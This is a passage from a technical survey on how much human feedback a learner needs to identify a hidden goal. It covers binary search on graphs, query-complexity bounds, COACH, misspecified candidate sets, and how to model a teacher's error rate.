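To reach the floor, the learner needs questions that split the remaining candidates in half. Like the reward questions described earlier, "Is this cell the goal?" almost always rules out just one cell. A learner limited to this type of question may need n − 1 of them even if the person never errs. For 10,000 cells, that is 9,999 in the worst case and about 5,000 on average. With 10% errors, the first such question yields 0.00025 bits of information, roughly 2,000 times less than an even split.

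*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy et al., 2023) uses a sparse reward of this kind to show how badly a standard IRL method can do. The learner starts at the root of a tree, chooses one of A branches at each of T steps, and ends at a leaf. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so there are Aᵀ candidate tasks, or 8,192 with two branches and 13 steps. Many IRL methods repeatedly guess a reward function and then train a policy for it by trial and error. In the tree, this training has to find the rewarded leaf, which takes on the order of Aᵀ interactions with the environment.

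These are interactions with the world, but the same count applies if a person watches each run and says only whether it ended at the right leaf. The learner may have to try 8,191 leaves before it knows which one is right.

With comments on each turn, the learner needs far fewer runs. Whether the person says the first turn was right or wrong, her answer rules out half of the leaves. Each later comment halves the leaves that remain, so 13 accurate comments identify the goal. The learner can't go back up the tree, so it has to start a new run after each wrong turn, but it needs at most 14 runs to reach the goal.

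Swamy and colleagues' remedy also gives the learner information about the route, because it starts the learner from states that an expert visited, working backwards from the last step. The number of interactions then grows polynomially in T instead of exponentially. Their bound for each step includes the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and in the tree this logarithm is proportional to T.

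*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) studies classification, where a learner has to label examples correctly. It defines a "query dimension" that depends on both the candidates and the questions the learner may ask, and proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed that is proportional to this dimension.

### Which way is the goal?

The tree is a special case, because its branches never meet again. In *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2015) proved that questions about direction work on any connected undirected graph. The learner knows the graph and can ask about any node. The person either says that this node is the target or names any edge from it that lies on a shortest path to the target. If the answers are accurate, log₂ n questions are always enough to find the target in a graph with n nodes.

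The learner asks about the node q with the smallest total distance to all remaining candidates. Suppose the person answers by naming the edge from q to v. Moving from q to v shortens the distance to every candidate that fits the answer by the length of that edge, and lengthens the distance to any other candidate by at most the same amount. If more than half of the candidates fitted the answer, v would have a smaller total distance than q, and the learner would have asked about v. So each answer leaves at most half of the candidates.

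On the 3-by-3 grid, this rule starts at the centre and, after the answer "right", moves to the middle of the right column, as GBS-IRL did earlier. On a 100-by-100 grid, 12 questions are enough.

Evaluative feedback conveys less than a named direction, but the learner can ask about the actions one at a time. With A actions, it needs at most A − 1 yes-or-no answers to find a correct one, so (A − 1) log₂ n answers are enough. On an open grid it needs fewer, because the answer to "Is it correct to step right from column 50?" is "yes" exactly when the goal is further right. Seven such questions find the column in a 100-by-100 grid and seven more find the row. The total is 14, compared with a lower bound of 13.3 for accurate yes-or-no answers.

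Having many actions can increase the number of questions a learner needs. In a star-shaped world of n cells, where one hub connects directly to every other cell, a learner that can ask which direction leads from the hub to the goal needs only one question. A learner that can only ask about one spoke at a time may have to ask about all n − 1. For trees in which each node has at most three neighbours, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues prove that 1 + 2 log₂ n yes-or-no questions about edges are enough.

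The result requires fewer conditions than Melo and Lopes's theorem, which has a neighbour condition that sparse goals rarely satisfy. But it needs moves that always succeed and that the learner can undo. In a ring of n cells where the learner can only step right, "right" is the correct direction from every cell except the goal, so an answer doesn't reveal how far away the goal is, and the learner may need n − 1 questions. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues also cover worlds between these two extremes. If every move lies on a round trip at most c times the move's length, the number of questions grows no faster than c ln n.

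A second reward can also prevent questions from halving the set of candidates. If two outer cells of the star carry equal rewards, the person may truthfully name the same one every time the learner asks at the hub. The learner may then have to check the remaining cells one by one to find the other. The information floor for two rewards is only about twice that for one, but the learner cannot get close to it with the questions available here. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues leave searching for several targets as an open problem.

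### When some directions are wrong

If each answer is correct with probability p, the learner updates the candidates' weights as the corridor learner did, then asks about the node with the smallest weighted total distance. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most

(1 − δ) · log₂ n / (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)),

plus terms that grow more slowly with n, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Apart from those terms, no method can improve on this for a corridor.

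For 10,000 nodes, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 24 questions, but the slower-growing terms are large at this size. The first stage of the published algorithm runs for 292 rounds, each of which either asks a question or sets aside a strong candidate for later checking. The theorem therefore describes how the number of questions grows on very large maps, and doesn't predict how many a person would need to answer on a grid of 10,000 cells.

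A simpler way to deal with errors is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This works in a corridor or a tree, where each question has one right answer. On a grid, "up" and "right" may both be correct, so truthful answers can split between them and leave no majority.

### When the learner has to walk

So far the learner could ask about any cell. In most of the systems described earlier, the person comments only on moves the learner has made, so the learner has to move to the cells where a comment is informative.

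Suppose the learner starts at the left end of a corridor of n cells and steps right until it gets a comment that its last step was wrong, which means it has just passed the goal. This can take n − 1 moves. Binary search doesn't help, because walking to the middle already takes half the length of the corridor. Goals in cells 80 and 81 produce different comments only on moves made in those two cells, so the learner has to reach one of them to tell the two goals apart.

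On a square grid, the learner can start in the bottom-left corner, move right until the human tells it to stop, and then move up in the same way. A grid with n cells is √n cells wide, so this takes at most 2(√n − 1) moves.

In a reversible binary tree, every node above the leaves has two branches, and the learner can also move back up. Any node may be the goal. The learner starts at the root and tries the left branch first at each node. If that is wrong, it goes back and tries the right, so it needs at most three moves per level. The number of levels grows with log₂ n, where n is the number of nodes.

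The table compares the worst-case number of questions or moves the learner needs to identify the goal when the person never errs. The person answers a question by giving a direction, and comments on a move by saying only "correct" or "incorrect".

| World and starting point | Cells | Questions about any cell | Moves, with comments on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, from one end | 100 | 6 | 99 |
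| | 10,000 | 13 | 9,999 |
| Square grid, from a corner | 100 | 6 | 18 |
| | 10,000 | 12 | 198 |
| Binary tree, from the root | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| | 16,383 | 13 | 39 |

The number of questions is nearly the same in all three worlds, but the number of moves depends on how far apart the cells are. In the corridor, the learner receives thousands of comments, and nearly all of them match its predictions.

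Many practical state spaces have shorter paths between states than a grid of the same size. A room with 13 on-off switches has 8,192 states, and no state is more than 13 moves from any other. If the person wants one particular setting, the learner can flip each switch once. From the feedback on each flip, it learns whether that switch should have changed, which halves the number of candidate goals. After 13 moves the learner knows the goal and only has to undo its wrong flips. A world with many separate features can therefore have a huge number of states without long paths between them.

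Planning the series of questions that takes the least effort is hard in general. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues prove that if questions about different nodes take different amounts of effort, deciding whether a given total effort is enough is PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. The proof doesn't directly cover a learner that walks between nodes, because it assumes a fixed effort for each node, whereas the effort of walking depends on where the learner is.

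The feedback needed depends on more than distance and the number of goals. On the five-by-five grid, no cell is more than eight moves from any other, and at least about 9 answers are needed at a 10% error rate. The brain-controlled cursor still took an average of 85 steps to find its first goal in the first live test, because the brain signals were noisy and the system also had to learn what they meant.

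### A bound for good-or-bad questions

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, bound the number of questions for a much wider range of reward functions. Their learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities and explores without any reward. It then chooses state-action pairs from what it has seen and asks a person whether each is "good" or "bad". It learns the reward function from the answers and uses it to plan. The learner can reuse the exploration data for other tasks, so a new task requires only new questions.

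The person may err, but for every pair the probability of the answer "good" has to differ from one half by more than a margin Δ. Someone who is right at least 90% of the time has a Δ of about 0.4. If an episode has H steps, the number of questions is at most on the order of

H · dim² / Δ²,

apart from logarithmic factors. H appears because the reward function may be different at each step. The accuracy of the final policy does not appear in the formula, and neither does the complexity of the world's rules. The quantity dim measures the variety of response models that the learner considers possible. If rewards depend linearly on d known features, dim is proportional to d, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of states.

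For a single hidden goal, the result is much less favourable. Dim depends mainly on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of questions such that, for each question, some two candidates agree on all the earlier questions but disagree on that one.

Suppose any of n cells may be the goal, and an action is "good" only if it enters the goal. The learner asks about the cells in order. Goals 7 and 8 give the same answers for the first six cells but different answers for cell 7, and the same pattern holds for goals k and k + 1 at every cell k up to n − 1. After those n − 1 answers, only one goal fits, so the eluder dimension is n − 1 and the bound grows with n².

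This calculation uses the eluder dimension at a fixed scale. Kong and Yang's final definition divides that dimension by a logarithm that grows without limit, which gives zero for any finite list of candidates. Taken literally, this would make the bound on the number of questions zero, so n − 1 is the only sensible value here.

The bound grows quickly because "good" means that an action earns the reward, not that it leads towards it. With a sparse reward, the learner is therefore asking whether each cell is the goal. If the reward could be 0 or 1 in any combination of cells, the eluder dimension would be n, compared with n − 1 for a single goal. Knowing that there is only one goal therefore hardly changes the bound, although it reduces the minimum information needed from n bits to log₂ n bits.

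The bound is loose even for goal tests. With 10,000 cells and Δ = 0.4, dim²/Δ² is about 620 million, before multiplying by H and the constants. A learner could instead ask about every cell 39 times and take the majority answer for each. These 390,000 questions get every cell right with probability at least 95%, by a standard probability bound. The number of questions this method needs grows as n log n, where n is the number of cells.

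Kong and Yang's learner also chooses all its questions before it receives any answers. The person can then answer them in one sitting, but the learner can't use binary search. In a corridor of n cells, each pair of neighbouring goals needs a question whose answer differs between them, and a question about a move can do this for at most two such pairs. A fixed list therefore needs at least (n − 1)/2 questions. For 10,000 cells that is 5,000 questions, compared with 14 yes-or-no questions if the learner chooses each one after receiving the previous answer.

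In Kong and Yang's simulations, where rewards were linear in known features, the active learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that did not choose its questions actively needed about 200. With Δ = 0.05, the active learner came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment. These results support choosing questions actively when rewards share features, but the simulations did not test the case of a single hidden goal.

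### If every state may have its own reward

A learner that allows any reward in any state has to learn one number for each state. Several papers bound how much data this takes, but the bounds are in different units (answers, demonstrations or episodes of exploration).

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) studies a person whose hidden reward function stays the same while the tasks change. If the learner can design the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn every state's reward to within ε, however many states there are. The learner gives each state a known bonus or penalty and two actions, one that stays there and one that leads to a reference state with zero reward. The person stays in a state only if its total reward is positive, so each demonstration shows, for every state, whether the hidden reward is above or below a certain value. The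 learner then adjusts the bonuses and penalties and repeats, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them. With 10,000 states, the person answers 9,999 yes-or-no questions in each demonstration, so they supply much more information as the number of states grows.

If the learner cannot choose the tasks, the person steps in only when the learner's policy is clearly worse than hers. For S states, Amin and colleagues' method makes at most on the order of S² log(S/ε) such mistakes. In the closely related setting they use for their analysis, an adversary can force any method to make on the order of S log(1/ε) mistakes, because each state's reward needs log₂(1/ε) halvings and the adversary tests one state at a time.

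Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, consider a learner that tries to find every reward function under which an expert's behaviour is optimal. With S states, it needs at least on the order of S samples of the expert's actions, even if it can ask for an action in any state and the expert always takes the same action there. A linear model of the world doesn't remove this dependence. They therefore study how well a given reward function fits the demonstrations instead. With a linear model, the exploration needed for this doesn't depend on the number of states. A candidate-task learner faces much the same problem for each task on its list.

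Without such a model, exploring the world becomes expensive. For A actions and episodes of H steps, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (S + log(1/δ))

episodes in the worst case, which grows with S² for large worlds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for a similar bound on exploring without a reward. If the learner visits one state too rarely, a reward function that puts everything on that state will defeat its plan. The hardest case is thus a sparse reward.

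According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, exploring enough to handle every possible reward takes about S times as much experience as learning one task, so it saves experience when the learner will face more than about S tasks. A learner that already knows the transition probabilities doesn't need this exploration, but it still needs the person's feedback.

Comparisons between whole runs lead to slower growth in some analyses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) find the best action in each state by asking a person to compare batches of runs. Their bound on the number of episodes is proportional to S, but it also depends on how easily the learner can reach each state. If the learner can reach some state with a probability of at most 1/S, the bound gains a factor of up to S². The bound for an earlier method in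 their comparison has a term that grows with S⁴.

Work from 2025 doesn't settle the question for a single goal. Qi, Yang and colleagues' square-root bound, described earlier, limits lost reward, not the feedback needed to identify a goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes when a person grades each run. That bound doesn't include the number of states, but it divides by λ, a measure of how well the runs separate the unknown weights behind each grade. Adding the same amount to the weights of every grade leaves all the grade probabilities unchanged, so λ as defined is always zero. This makes the bound infinite, so it doesn't show how regret grows with the number of states.

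The main results compare as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Analysis | What it counts | Growth with S states |
|---|---|---|
| Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues, one goal | Questions about direction | At most log S |
| Kong and Yang, one goal | Good-or-bad questions | At most S² |
| Amin and colleagues, learner designs tasks | Full demonstrations | None |
| Amin and colleagues, tasks given | Mistakes | Between S and S² |
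| Lazzati and colleagues, all fitting rewards | Samples of expert actions | At least S |
| Lazzati and colleagues, unknown rules | Episodes of exploration | S² |

### What experiments have measured

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that samples sparse-reward candidates, enlarges the state space step by step, and plots how many feedback iterations the learner needs to identify the goal. Such an experiment would give the most direct evidence. Several experiments come close, but they keep the state space the same size or vary something else.

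*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a sparse reward, testing on mazes with 49 states, three of which carry rewards. The active learner chooses which of 100 mazes to watch an expert in. After 20 demonstrations, it performs as well as a learner that takes the mazes in order does after 100. The active learner often chooses mazes in which walls block all the goals. The expert then wanders at random, which shows that the reachable states all have the same reward. The experiment measures the benefit of choosing mazes well, but not how the number of demonstrations needed grows with the state space, because every maze has the same number of states.

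*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses grids of 36 and 49 cells, while Bajgar and colleagues use random grids of 64 and 100. In each paper, the grids differ in more than size, so comparing their curves can't isolate the effect of adding cells. For example, Bajgar and colleagues' 100-cell grid has only two possible starting states, while an episode on the 64-cell grid can start anywhere. Both papers give every cell in these random grids its own reward.

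*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a grid of 256 cells into 64 blocks and gives all but three blocks a negative reward. Its plots compare results for different numbers of demonstrations and different algorithm settings on the same grid.

Melo and Lopes varied the size of the world but not the number of candidates. Identifying one of their 500 candidates takes 9 bits. In the driving simulation, if the expert's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong actions, each answer carries at most 1.65 bits, so a learner needs at least 5.4 questions. Their learner needed about 10, less than twice this minimum. This suggests that a learner can get fairly close to the minimum in a large world when the list of candidates is short.

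If a learner uses a fixed number of particles (candidate goals), the amount of feedback it needs could misleadingly appear not to grow with the state space. With 100 particles, it needs about 12.5 yes-or-no answers at a 10% error rate to pick one, whether the grid has 100 cells or 10,000. But on the larger grid, a random sample of 100 goals would nearly always miss the true one. An experiment on growth would therefore have to report how often the learner identified the right goal. It would also have to count comments and moves separately.

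## When the teacher or the goal does not fit the model

The amounts of feedback calculated so far are enough only if the true goal is one of the learner's candidates and the person comments as the feedback model assumes. But the person may want something that no candidate describes, may judge a move by how well the learner has been doing, or may keep making the same mistake. In each case, the learner can pass its threshold with the wrong goal.

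### Sure of a goal that nobody chose

Suppose cell 5 of the corridor has a wet floor, and the person only wants the learner to keep out of it. Every move that ends in another cell is correct. The learner's list contains only the five single-cell goals, all equally likely, and the learner assumes an error rate of 10%.

The learner steps right from cell 3 and then stays in cell 4 twice. The person truthfully says "correct" each time. The learner's belief that cell 4 is the goal rises to 0.984, although the person would be just as happy to see the learner in cell 1. If the learner stays in cell 4, every further comment will strengthen this mistaken belief.

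Checking how well the goals fit doesn't help yet, because cell 4 predicts all three signals. The learner first has to make some moves that would be wrong if cell 4 were the goal. Suppose it goes back and forth between cells 4 and 3, and the person says "correct" every time. Praise for the step left contradicts goals 4 and 5, and praise for the step right contradicts goals 1 to 3. Each round trip contradicts every goal once, so the ratios between the beliefs stay the same, and the learner remains 98% sure of cell 4 even though half of its new predictions fail.

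### Adding "none of these" to the list

A learner can detect this if its list includes the hypothesis that none of the goals is right. The simplest version of this hypothesis gives every signal a probability of 0.5, whatever the move. Suppose "none of these" starts with a probability of 0.05 and each of the five goals with 0.19. After the first three comments, the probability of "none of these" is 0.04. Each round trip then multiplies its weight by 0.25 and the weight of every goal by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its probability reaches 0.73 after four round trips and 0.95 after six.

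Adding the "none of these" hypothesis does little harm when the list of goals is complete. If the person errs 10% of the time, each comment divides the odds of "none of these" against the true goal by about 1.4 on average. But if the person errs more than about 27% of the time while the learner assumes 10%, "none of these", which treats each comment as a coin flip, eventually becomes more probable than the true goal. The people who taught the Brown University robot complex tasks erred more often than that, so a learner that assumed 10% would have tended to reject the right task.

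Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a more flexible test for robot arms. Each candidate θ is a set of weights on features of a motion, such as the distance between a cup and the table. The weights give every motion a cost C_θ, and the probability that a person demonstrates a motion x is proportional to

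exp(−β · C_θ(x)).

If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if β is large, they nearly always choose a motion with a low cost. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with θ, so it keeps a probability for each combination of the two. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, none of the candidates explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot can report this. All the weight vectors must have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

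At β = 0, every candidate makes the same prediction, so the input does not change the belief over θ. The same is true under the coin-flip hypothesis in the corridor.

In one example, the robot knew three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. After a noisy human demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights with fairly high confidence. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's features. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

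Full inference is too slow when a person pushes the arm during a task, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push u with the smallest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the push has a squared size of 10. If u\* has a squared size of 9, nearly all of the effort went into known features, and β is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 3, much of the effort served some other purpose, and β is only 0.5.

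The robot uses trials in which people were told what to correct to learn how β relates to the probability that its features explain a push. It multiplies its usual learning step by that probability. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright and the robot's only feature was distance to the table, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. The robot that estimated β mostly ignored the pushes, so it avoided learning a false preference but still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

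The best response to a flag depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives only occasional corrections could discard the input and carry on. A candidate-task learner could also draw new candidates, as a particle filter does when none of its particles fits.

The researchers tested only small sets of features. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the robot may mistake a missing objective for a little noise if a listed objective happens to explain the person's input fairly well. A richer list makes this more likely because it can plausibly explain more inputs. Only more varied input can expose the mistake, as the trips between cells 3 and 4 did.

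### Praise that depends on past performance

Even when the list of possible tasks includes the right one, a person may not judge a move by whether it is the best one. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this before they introduced Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

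Each worker watched three runs and rated every step from −50 to 50. The first two runs were bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group, but the third was always alright. Its first step was therefore identical for everyone:

| First two runs | Mean rating of the first step in the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The ratings after bad runs differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People therefore praised or criticised the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

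COACH treats such feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose the route through the green cells is worth 0.2, the detour 0.6 and the shortest permitted route 0.9:

| The dog's usual route | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
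|---|---|---|
| Through the green cells | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Detour | 0 | +0.3 |
| Shortest route | −0.3 | 0 |

Under this model, a trainer praises the best action less as the dog adopts it. The trainer praises the detour at first, when it improves on what the dog usually does, and criticizes it later, once the dog usually does better. Trainers can use this change in feedback to teach in stages.

The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the detour should get a rating of 0 for doing so again, but people gave it −18.3, significantly below zero. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the best one as well as with its past behavior. Wang suggests another reason, that trainers become disappointed with a learner that doesn't improve.

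### Learning from the advantage directly

COACH has no list of tasks. It adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π after each piece of feedback f:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and the gradient ∇π(s, a) shows how to make the action more likely. For example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of stepping right to 1/(1 + e^−θ), and this probability is now 0.5. With α = 1, feedback of +1 for stepping right raises it to 0.62, and feedback of −1 lowers it to 0.38. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

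People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, while the robot in the main demonstration chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH therefore applies feedback to an action from six steps earlier and, to a lesser extent, to the actions before it. Using COACH, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. These results show that COACH can work on a robot, but because the only trainer was an expert, they provide little evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

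Wang compared the algorithms in a simulated grid of 8 by 5 cells, using three kinds of feedback. When the simulated trainer rewarded each correct action, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, avoided finishing the task because continuing earned more reward. TAMER did well with that feedback but could fail when the reward came mainly at the goal. COACH learned from the goal reward only when feedback also applied to earlier actions, and Wang concluded that it could learn from all three kinds of feedback.

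Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the feedback is reward, policy feedback or advantage. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from the raw pixels of the game Minecraft.

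### What a Bayesian learner would have to add

A Bayesian learner could keep its candidate tasks and allow for this kind of feedback by making its feedback model depend on its policy π as well as on the state, action and task. Pr(f | s, a, t) would then become Pr(f | s, a, t, π). For each candidate task, the learner would calculate the action's advantage under its current policy, then predict praise if the advantage is positive and criticism if it is negative. The dog experiment doesn't match this rule exactly, so the learner should also consider that the person may be using a fixed standard.

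Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In one, the dog should take the shortest permitted route. In the other, the person wants it to visit a cell on the detour, so the detour is best. The dog, which has been walking through the green cells, now takes the detour and gets praise. If the learner assumes a fixed standard with 10% errors, its belief in the second task rises to 0.9. If it considers a fixed standard and an advantage-based one equally likely, the belief rises only to 0.64, because an advantage-based teacher would probably praise the improvement in either task.

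Later, when the dog usually takes the shortest route, it takes the detour once more and gets criticism. Under a fixed standard, one of the two signals must be an error whichever task is true, so they cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. But both signals are expected if the person wants the shortest route and judges by improvement. That combination has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the other three combinations of task and standard have 0.09 each. The seemingly inconsistent feedback has therefore raised the belief in the shortest-route task to 0.83.

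This takes more computation than the corridor model because the learner has to evaluate its policy under every candidate task, and again whenever the policy changes. It also has to record which policy it was following at each comment, so that it can replay the feedback for candidates added later. Because the person sees only the learner's actions, if the learner makes an odd move to test a goal, the person may conclude that its policy has got worse.

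### The same mistake three times

The corridor model also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the true goal is cell 4, but from where the person sits, a step from cell 4 to cell 5 looks like reaching the goal. The learner starts three runs in cell 4 and steps right, and the person says "correct" each time. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the learner's belief in cell 5 rises from 0.2 to 0.692, then 0.953 and then 0.995. It passes a threshold of 0.95 after the second comment, although both comments come from the same misjudgement.

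A better model separates lasting misreadings from momentary slips. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person always misreads a particular move, and a 5% chance of a slip in each comment. The total error rate is 9.5%, almost the same as before, but three identical comments now raise the belief in cell 5 only to 0.83. Under the old model, they favoured cell 5 over cell 4 by a factor of 729. Under the new one, the factor is about 19, and more repetitions cannot raise it above 19, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05.

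The learner then has a reason to ask about other moves. If the person truthfully approves a step left from cell 5 and then approves staying in cell 4, the new model gives cell 4 a higher probability of being the goal than cell 5. The old model would need four such signals to reach the same result. Majority voting has the same weakness, since asking the same question 39 times doesn't help if the person misreads it every time.

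The error rate can also vary with the action. The method of He and colleagues allows for this by giving near-misses some chance of praise. They tested it on a virtual dog that might catch a rat even from the second-best position, and a trainer who sees such a lucky catch may reward it. They report that the method still performed well in simulations where trainers followed a different pattern from the one it assumes.

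### Trusting the person too much or too little

Even independent errors cause false confidence if the learner assumes too few of them. Suppose only two goals are left, each comment separates them, and the learner stops once its belief in one exceeds 0.95. If it assumes 10% errors, it stops when one goal is two comments ahead. If it assumes 30%, it waits for a lead of four. The results follow from a standard calculation for random walks:

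| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Average comments before stopping | Wrong goal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 5.0 | 0.02% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.4 | 15.5% |

In the last row, the learner stops with a belief of 0.988 but is right only 84.5% of the time. A learner that overestimates the teacher's error rate needs a few extra comments, while one that underestimates it chooses the wrong goal much more often.

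Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. Their β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. They compared three learners: one that always assumed β = 1, one that estimated β, and one that was given the true value. When the simulated feedback was very unreliable, the learner that estimated β did much better than the one that assumed β = 1 and about as well as the one given the true value.

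Their proofs show why a low estimate of β is safer. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function fits the choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the learner gives to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so a single mistake can badly distort the inference when the assumed β is high.

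To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told people which of four known reward functions to pursue and asked for feedback five times on each. The estimates also helped when people's errors followed systematic biases, both in simulation and in a user study. The researchers say they chose this way of estimating β for simplicity over practicality. Twenty answers give only a rough figure. If someone errs 10% of the time, the estimated error rate has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

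Calibration on a known goal could also help the learner tell whether the person is careless or the true goal is missing from its list of candidates. If the person made few errors during calibration but no candidate fits their comments on the real task, a missing goal is the more likely explanation. This assumes that the real task is no harder to judge than the calibration task.

### Choosing when to ask, and in what form

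People may be reliable about some parts of a task and inattentive to others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at widely varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or didn't pay attention to it. In the model, each feature i has its own reliability βᵢ and weight θᵢ, and only their product affects the demonstrations, so a product of zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or wasn't attending to it (βᵢ = 0).

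The robot resolves this in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulated motions that either optimise the feature or ignore it, and works out which set of features the person most likely neglected. A language model helps by rating which features matter for the task.
3. It names these features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.
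4. It relearns the reward, giving the old and new demonstrations different reliabilities for each feature.

In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward function significantly better than random requests or further unguided demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's starting belief and to choose which pairs of motions a person should compare. Both approaches start from a fixed set of features, so the robot cannot ask about a feature outside that set.

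The best kind of feedback to request also depends on how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low. One likely reason is that a learner can choose to compare two motions with very different total rewards, which even an unreliable person can usually rank correctly. At β = 0.1, a person would choose correctly 52% of the time between two options whose rewards differ by 1, but 88% of the time if they differ by 20. A learner that overestimates β may therefore request the wrong kind of feedback and give it too much weight.

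Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose between approvals, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and other formats as it learns which side effects to avoid. It first groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / n(f)).

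ψ is the probability that the person will answer, C is the cost of answering, t is the current round and n is the number of answers received in that format so far. The second term encourages the robot to try formats it has rarely used. The paper calls V information gain, but V measures how much the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback after learning, so dividing by V favours formats from which the robot has learned well.

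Suppose people answer 90% of approval questions at a cost of 1, with a remaining gap of 0.5. Without the second term, the score for asking for approval is 1.8. If they provide half of the requested demonstrations at a cost of 4, with a gap of 0.1, the score for requesting a demonstration is 1.25, so the robot asks for approval. The method learned efficiently in four simulated domains, but it assumes that every answer is accurate and has no β or ε to account for an unreliable person.

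A learner can also save effort by asking for help less often. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that asks only when its performance stalls or falls. The arm learned to pick up a cube in every test while using 13.2% of its question budget, compared with 26.6% when it asked as often as it could. Asking at random moments worked just as well and used 12.6%, so the saving came from the number of questions rather than their timing. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this result to the simplicity of the task.

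That robot could also measure its progress, because it received a reward for grasping the cube and knew its distance from it. A learner with a hidden goal has no such measure, so it would need a different trigger, such as a rising belief in "none of these". It would then have to choose a question whose answer could show whether the list or the person is at fault.
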